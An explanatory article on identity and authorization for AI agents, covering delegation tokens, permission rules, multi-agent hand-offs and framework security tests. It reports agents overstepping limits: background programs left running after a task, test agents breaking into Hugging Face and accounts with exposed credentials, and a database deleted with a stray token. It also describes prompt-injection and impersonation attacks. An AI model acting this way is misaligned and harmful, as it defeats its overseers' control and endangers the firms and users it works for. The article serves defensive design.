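Some tasks kept running after the requests that started them. When a researcher asked Ash to monitor a file, it started two background programs with no stopping condition and said the setup was complete. Researchers also told two agents to respond to each other, and the exchange lasted at least nine days and used about 60,000 tokens. Background programs are another reason that disabling an agent's login may not be enough to switch it off, since they may keep running on its machine.

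The agents also had successes. They refused to forge an email's sender, and one turned down more than 14 variations on a request that used fake administrator commands. An agent called Doug warned another, Mira, that a researcher's requests looked like an attempt at manipulation, and they agreed to be more careful. When someone emailed both agents claiming to be their real owner and saying that an impostor had taken over his accounts, they didn't believe him. But they checked his story by asking the Discord account he said had been stolen, so if the story had been true, the impostor would have fooled them.

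Shapira and colleagues looked for examples of failure and didn't try to estimate how often failures happen. They didn't record every unsuccessful attack, and the agents had far more freedom on their machines than a careful firm would allow. The study also doesn't compare these agents with agents that use their owners' accounts.

The separate machines did provide some containment. By default, OpenClaw on a researcher's laptop could have reached all the files and credentials there, whereas these agents could use only what their owners had given them. But an agent that reads its owner's mail needs access to that mail wherever it runs. A stranger who can persuade the agent can then reach the mail too.

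In one failed attempt, a researcher asked Jarvis to change a bank account number in a stored email. He pointed out that Jarvis shared its storage with the mail server, so it might be able to edit the file directly. Jarvis refused and kept to the normal mail tools. It stayed within its limits because of how the model behaved, since the machine's permissions might well have let it go further.

### Systems nobody had granted

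A separate account contains an agent only if the agent uses no other access. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing for cybersecurity skills broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, found that about 700 of roughly 1,200 agents had joined the attack, even though they were supposed to be isolated from one another (*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration...*, August 2026).

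According to eSecurity Planet's *Rogue OpenAI Agent Hit More Than One Target, New Disclosures Show* (2026), OpenAI later disclosed that the agents had also accessed four accounts on four services besides Hugging Face during the same incident. The credentials for those accounts had been exposed publicly. Fortune (2026) reports that another group of OpenAI's agents had taken over a German wiki site earlier in the year. OpenAI confirmed this only after Reuters reported it.

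Nobody had granted the agents access to any of these systems. That limits what a firm can expect from each advantage of a separate account:

- **Logs:** If an agent uses a credential it has found, the service's log names the owner of that credential. The agent's own account may not appear at all.
- **Permissions:** The firm's settings control what the agent's account may do, but have no effect on a second account that the agent gets into.
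- **Revocation:** Disabling the agent's account doesn't revoke other people's credentials or end sessions that the agent has opened with them.
- **Group boundaries:** Keeping an agent out of another team's files works only if it can't find a key to them.

The agents that attacked Hugging Face were being tested on their hacking ability, so their behaviour is a poor guide to how often an invoice agent would do anything similar. But the agent that deleted PocketOS's database used a stray token during ordinary work.

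A firm can reduce the risk with controls that don't depend on the agent's account. It can block connections to every system except those the agent needs, which would make many stray credentials useless to the agent. It can also search the files the agent can read for passwords and keys, and replace any it finds. If someone at Priya's firm pasted the payment portal's key into a spreadsheet among the agent's 3,000 files, the agent could use the portal even though no administrator gave it permission.

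## Permissions that name both the user and the agent

If the invoice agent uses Priya's access, the file store checks her permissions but can't distinguish the agent's requests from her own. If the agent uses its own account, the log shows the agent, but the file store can't identify who asked and will open a memo that Priya isn't allowed to read. To avoid both problems, the agent can have its own identity and present a token that also names Priya when it works for her. The file store can then log both names and check both sets of permissions.

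The basic standard for tokens that name both the user and the agent dates from 2020. It leaves each service to decide how to combine the two sets of permissions, and it only helps with services that can read the agent's name in the token.

### One name or two

Many access tokens are lists of labelled statements, called *claims*. The authorization server, which issues the tokens, typically signs them so that nobody can alter them unnoticed. If an agent impersonates Priya at the file store, its token might contain these claims:

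```
{
  "aud": "https://files.firm.example",
  "exp": 1796119200,
  "sub": "priya@firm.example"
}
```

Here "aud" is the service the token is for, "exp" is the time it expires (in seconds since the start of 1970), and "sub" is the subject, the person whose rights it carries. A delegation token adds an actor:

```
{
  "aud": "https://files.firm.example",
  "exp": 1796119200,
  "sub": "priya@firm.example",
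  "act": { "sub": "invoice-agent@firm.example" }
}
```

*RFC 8693*, the standard that defines the "act" claim, calls this delegation because the agent keeps a separate identity and everyone understands that it is representing somebody.

Impersonation can still come with limited access. The first token could expire after a minute or cover a single folder, and the file store would still treat its requests as Priya's. Connector tokens often fall between impersonation and naming both the user and the agent, because they can name the app (in a "client_id" claim) but usually not the particular agent.

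*Identity Management for Agentic AI* (South, 2025) is a paper for the OpenID Foundation, which maintains login standards. It argues that delegation should replace impersonation, largely for the sake of accountability. Accountability is also NIST's concern about shared logins.

### How an agent gets a token with both names

The 2020 standard describes *token exchange*, in which software trades one token for another. Suppose Priya asks the invoice agent to sort out the dispute:

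1. Priya signs in, and the agent's software receives a token that represents her, called the subject token.
2. The agent uses its own credential to get a token that represents itself, called the actor token.
3. The agent's software sends both to the authorization server. It can also specify the service it wants to use and the scope it needs.
4. The server checks both tokens and decides whether this agent may act for Priya. Her token can settle this with a "may_act" claim that names the agent.
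5. The server issues a new token with Priya as the subject and the agent as the actor. In one of the standard's examples, the new token lasts one minute.
6. The agent presents the new token to the file store.

A firm can use token exchange and still end up with impersonation. If the software leaves out the actor token in step 3, the new token can name only Priya. Even if the software sends both tokens, the server's settings determine whether the new token names both Priya and the agent. An administrator should therefore check the tokens the server issues, not just whether the product supports the standard.

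The new token also doesn't depend on the old ones. If Priya's original token is revoked, the new one may remain valid until it expires, because the standard doesn't require that revoking one also revokes the other. This is a good reason to issue tokens that last minutes instead of days.

### Whose permissions count

Jones and colleagues require the service to base its decision on the token's main claims and the current actor. They don't specify how to combine the user's rights with the agent's. The file store could apply any of these rules:

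| Rule | Reach | Files | Files the task doesn't need |
|---|---|---|---|
| The user's rights | U | 12,000 | 11,960 |
| The agent's rights | A | 3,000 | 2,960 |
| Both required | U ∩ A | 2,000 | 1,960 |
| Both required, plus a grant for this task (T) | U ∩ A ∩ T | 40 | 0 |

Logging both names doesn't protect any files if the service uses either of the first two rules. The third rule deals with the confused deputy problem because the file store checks Priya's permissions as well as the agent's, so she can't use the agent to read the 1,000 files that are closed to her. It protects her colleagues' ledger entries in the same way. Anthropic's planned check of the requester's permissions in Claude Tag would be a rule of this kind.

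The rule also blocks some useful work. Suppose Priya wants to know whether the bank account in the supplier's email matches the one on file, and only the purchasing managers may open the file. An agent with its own rights could answer yes or no without showing her the account number. If the file store requires both Priya and the agent to have access, the agent can't open the file for her. The firm could build a separate tool that only compares account numbers, which is safer than letting the agent read the file and trusting it to reveal only whether they match.

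The fourth rule is the only one that limits the agent to the 40 papers, but it can't give the agent new rights. If three of the delivery notes are in a folder closed to the agent's account, the agent can open only 37 papers, even if Priya has approved all 40. The agent's own limit is useful when she approves too much. If she accepts a request for "all files", the agent can reach 2,000 files instead of 12,000.

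### Writing down a permission for forty files

An ordinary scope such as "read files" can't express the fourth rule. Lodderstedt, Richer and Campbell, in *RFC 9396*, describe *rich authorization requests*, which let an app ask for something much more specific, such as permission to transfer 45 euros to a particular merchant. If the 40 papers are in one folder, the agent's request could look like this:

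```
{
  "type": "https://files.firm.example/access",
  "permissions": [
    { "path": "/disputes/invoice", "access": ["read"] }
  ]
}
```

The authorization server shows Priya the details and requests her consent. If she agrees, it passes the details to the file store, either inside the token or when the file store queries it about the token. The file store then has to enforce them.

If the papers are scattered, the agent may not know which ones to request. The standard lets the app leave a blank for the user to fill in, for example by choosing which bank accounts to share. Priya could pick the files herself, but she might miss the delivery notes in the warehouse folder, and choosing forty files is nearly as tedious as uploading them.

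Developers can also ask for more access than they intend, because a request that lists several actions and several kinds of data covers every combination. In an example from Lodderstedt and colleagues, a request that lists the actions "read" and "write" and the data types "contacts" and "photos" lets the app read and write both. An app that only needs to read contacts and write photos needs a separate entry for each.

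Each service defines its own types of request, so a format that works with one file store may not work with another. Zehavi (2026), in *OAuth 2.0 RAR Metadata and Error Signaling*, notes that the standard provides no way for a service to describe its types to an app, so developers have to agree on the format separately. Zehavi's draft would let apps look up the format and find out which necessary details are missing from a request.

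### Handing work to a second agent

The invoice agent might ask a second agent, a document reader, to check three delivery notes. It exchanges its token for one that the reader can use:

```
{
  "aud": "https://files.firm.example",
  "sub": "priya@firm.example",
  "act": {
    "sub": "document-reader@firm.example",
    "act": { "sub": "invoice-agent@firm.example" }
  }
}
```

The outer actor is the agent currently doing the work, and the inner one is the agent that delegated it. An investigator can trace the work back to Priya by reading inwards. But under the standard, a service must ignore the inner actors when it decides whether to allow access, because they are included only for information.

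Access can widen by accident when one agent passes work to another. Suppose both the user and the agent must have permission to open a file, and the invoice agent can reach 2,000 files when working for Priya. If it passes the work to a reader agent whose account can open 5,000 files, 4,000 of which Priya can also open, the reader agent can reach those 4,000 for her. An attacker could exploit this with a hidden instruction that gets the invoice agent to pass its work to an agent with more access.

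To prevent it, the authorization server must ensure that each new token grants no more access than the previous one. Every file the reader can open must therefore be one the invoice agent can also open. In this case, the invoice agent has access to the 40 papers, and the reader's access can be limited to the three delivery notes. A malicious instruction in a delivery note could then affect only an agent that can open those three files.

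Token exchange allows this kind of narrowing but doesn't guarantee it. The server can easily check whether one list of file paths is contained in another. Checking other permissions may require knowing how a particular service works, since "write" includes "read" in some services but not in others. Lodderstedt and colleagues say that no standard method exists for comparing two arbitrary requests.

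South describes another approach, using token formats called Macaroons and Biscuits. An agent can add restrictions to one of these tokens and pass it on without contacting the server, and the next agent can't remove those restrictions. This saves time but makes access harder to revoke, because the server may have no record of which restricted versions exist. South calls revocation largely unsolved in such systems and suggests limiting how many times an agent can use a credential. A token that allows only three reads would stop working after the reader had opened the three delivery notes.

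### A live record of who may act for whom

Ibrahim and Li (2026), in *Overlaying Governance*, object to writing permissions into tokens at all, because a token's contents don't change after the server issues it. In their framework, a central system keeps a live record of users, agents and delegations, and services consult it at each request. An agent may open a file only if three conditions hold:

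- A user who may open the file has delegated to the agent, directly or through other agents.
- The file is within what that delegation covers.
- The agent has an active session in the part of the organization that the file belongs to.

A delegation can also expire, apply only on the company network, or forbid the agent from passing the work on. If Priya cancels her delegation to the invoice agent, the document reader loses access too, because its access depended on that delegation.

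In the framework's main example, a programmer, Alice, delegates to a planning agent. The planner gives one agent permission to read a design document and can give a second agent permission to change code. Suppose the document contains an instruction to push the code to production. The reading agent may be fooled, but it can't act on the instruction itself because it only has permission to read the document. It might still pass the instruction back to the planner, which could then ask the coding agent to carry it out. The framework would allow this if Alice's delegation covered the change.

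Ibrahim and Li prove that adding agents to an existing permission system in this way doesn't change what people can open, and that an agent can get access only through a valid chain from someone who has it. The proof assumes accurate records, and the protection works only if every request goes through the check. They also timed the checks on simulated versions of Google Drive and Slack. In the largest test, with over 780,000 recorded relationships, the median check took just under 7 milliseconds. The average check took 2.2 times as long as it did without agents, because a few checks were much slower.

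### Testing frameworks against a hijacked agent

Developers often build multi-agent systems with a framework, a package of ready-made software for running agents. Dantuluri and Sundi (2026), in *Delegation Without Trust*, examined what four common ones do to contain an agent whose output an attacker fully controls. They set five security goals:

1. The agent can't exceed the authority that somebody delegated to it.
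2. Each hand-over can only narrow that authority.
3. A thief can't use a stolen credential from another machine or program.
4. Administrators can cut off a compromised agent quickly.
5. Investigators can trace every privileged action through a chain of delegation.

They then considered four attacks: misusing an agent's legitimate rights (the confused deputy), replaying a stolen token, using prompt injection to gain extra permissions, and taking over a sub-agent that has more access than it needs. They ran the attacks in LangGraph, with a script in place of a model, and inspected the code of CrewAI and AutoGen. For the Model Context Protocol, they relied on its specification.

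By default, LangGraph, CrewAI and AutoGen prevented none of the four attacks. The Model Context Protocol offered partial protection against replay, because each of its tokens is for one particular server. This doesn't mean the frameworks are faulty, because none is presented as an authorization system and developers are supposed to add one.

Dantuluri and Sundi also checked nine standards and token formats against eight requirements, and none met them all. They say token exchange can trace a chain of delegation and issue short-lived tokens, but doesn't provide revocation or make stolen tokens useless.

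To fill the gaps, they wrote a broker, a program of about 160 lines that runs outside the model and checks every tool call. It blocked all four attacks and rejected 200,000 forged tokens. They also simulated 2,000 cases in which an attacker takes over a sub-agent in a system with 8,100 possible actions. The attacker could carry out all 8,100 when the agents shared one broad credential, but an average of only 1.5 with the broker.

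That difference is less impressive than it looks because the broker limits an agent to its assigned task, and the comparison was with a system that had no limits. The 1.5 mostly reflects how small the paper's tasks were, and the paper acknowledges that the size of the reduction depends on this ratio. The more useful result is that the attacker's reach stayed the size of the task however large the rest of the system was. But defining those tasks would be the hard part for a real firm.

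The claim to have blocked the confused deputy also needs qualifying, because the broker can stop only misuse that goes beyond the grant. The tests didn't include a live model, and the code isn't public. Both researchers work for VotalAI, which sells a related product.

Evidence from real systems suggests that missing standards aren't the main problem yet. Dantuluri and Sundi cite a study by Zhou and colleagues of 7,973 live servers that use the Model Context Protocol, more than 40% of which offered tools without any authentication. Zhou and colleagues also tested 119 servers that used OAuth and found at least one flaw in each.

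### What is standard and what is only proposed

South concludes that current OAuth standards work well when an agent stays within one organization and the user is present, but less well when an agent works across companies, runs for days or serves a group.

*Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents*, which South and others presented at the 2025 ICML machine-learning conference, proposes adding a token to OAuth that records a person's delegation to an agent. Ibrahim and Li say this would let firms keep their existing login systems, but they raise the same objection to it as to other fixed tokens. Both papers recommend that firms limit which data an agent can reach instead of trying to list every action it might take.

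NIST hasn't settled on a design. In its 2026 concept paper, NIST mostly asks questions, but it prefers agents to have their own credentials, which fits delegation better than impersonation.

Software makers also lack a common way to use the "act" claim. *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation* (McGuinness, 2026), a draft that tries to fix this, points out that existing standards don't represent actors consistently across different kinds of token or define how to mark whether an actor is a person or a program.

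| Document | What it covers | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Jones and colleagues | Token exchange and the "act" claim | Proposed Standard, 2020 |
| Lodderstedt and colleagues | Detailed permission requests | Proposed Standard |
| McGuinness | Consistent use of the actor claim | Draft of April 2026, due to expire on November 1 unless renewed |
| Zehavi | Descriptions of request types | Draft of June 2026 |

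("Proposed Standard" is a formal status for an approved internet standard, and developers can use such standards now. A draft can change or lapse.)

### Jobs that run when nobody is there

Suppose the invoice agent checks for unpaid invoices at 6 a.m. each day. If Priya set up the job, the authorization server can issue a refresh token that lets the agent get new tokens in her name while she is asleep. The job should stop when she leaves the firm, which is safe but may surprise colleagues who relied on it.

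If the job belongs to the whole department, no particular person is asking for it. Ibrahim and Li require every agent to have a user's delegation, so the firm would have to name someone, perhaps the head of accounts. Each check would then appear in the log as if she had asked for it, and the agent would work within her permissions, which may be very broad. It seems more accurate to let the agent act for itself, with only its own name in the token. The file store would then apply only the agent's rights, so the firm would need to cut the agent's access from 3,000 files to those the job requires.

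An unattended agent sometimes needs a decision from a person. South recommends a standard called Client Initiated Backchannel Authentication, which sends a request and a short explanation to the person's phone. The agent can do other work until the answer arrives.

An approval can also become outdated before the agent uses it. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (Shajari, 2026) gives the example of a trading order that waits in a queue while the agent's limit shrinks. If the software treats the order as already approved, it may carry out a trade the agent is no longer allowed to make. If Priya approves a ledger correction on Friday and moves to another team over the weekend, the ledger should check her permissions again before it makes the change on Monday. Shajari built a system that makes such late checks, but tested it only in simulated trading.

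### Answers that a whole channel can read

A token with one subject doesn't suit an agent that serves a group, because the agent may draw on files that only one member can open and post the answer where everyone in the channel can read it. South notes that no widely used protocol limits an agent to what every member may see.

Checking the permissions of the agent and the person who asked doesn't protect files from other people who can read the answer. When Priya asks in the channel she shares with Tomas, the both-required rule lets the agent open 2,000 files. Tomas can open only 900 of those, so the answer could show him something from the other 1,100. The agent could reply to Priya privately, or the software could limit it to the 900 files that Priya, Tomas and the agent may all open. To set that limit, the software would need a list of everyone who can read the channel, and the standard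 token has no agreed place for one.

### Websites that can't tell an agent from its user

If the payment portal offers only a login page, the agent can't present a token that names both Priya and itself. It has to sign in as Priya, so it gives the portal only her identity.

Web Bot Auth, a proposed standard, lets an agent sign its web requests, much as OpenAI's dots do. According to South, a website can use the signature to identify the company whose agent is visiting. The signature doesn't show that Priya has allowed the agent to view invoices but not pay them.

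Inside a firm, an agent can reach older systems through a gateway. The agent presents its detailed token to the gateway, which checks it and then uses an ordinary key to access the old system. The gateway can log the names of both the user and the agent, and it can refuse requests outside the grant. The old system still records only the key's owner, so an auditor has to look at both logs.

### Harm that the grant allows

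Suppose Priya has granted the agent permission to read the 40 papers, reply to the supplier and correct one ledger entry. A hidden instruction in the supplier's email could make the agent attach a confidential contract from among the 40 papers to its reply, or enter the wrong total in the ledger. All the checks would pass, because Priya's permissions, the agent's permissions and the task grant all allow reading the papers, sending the reply and changing the entry.

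A more detailed grant could specify the new total, so that the ledger would reject any other figure. But Priya would have to give that permission at the end of the job, like any other approval, and it would protect the firm only if she checked the figure.
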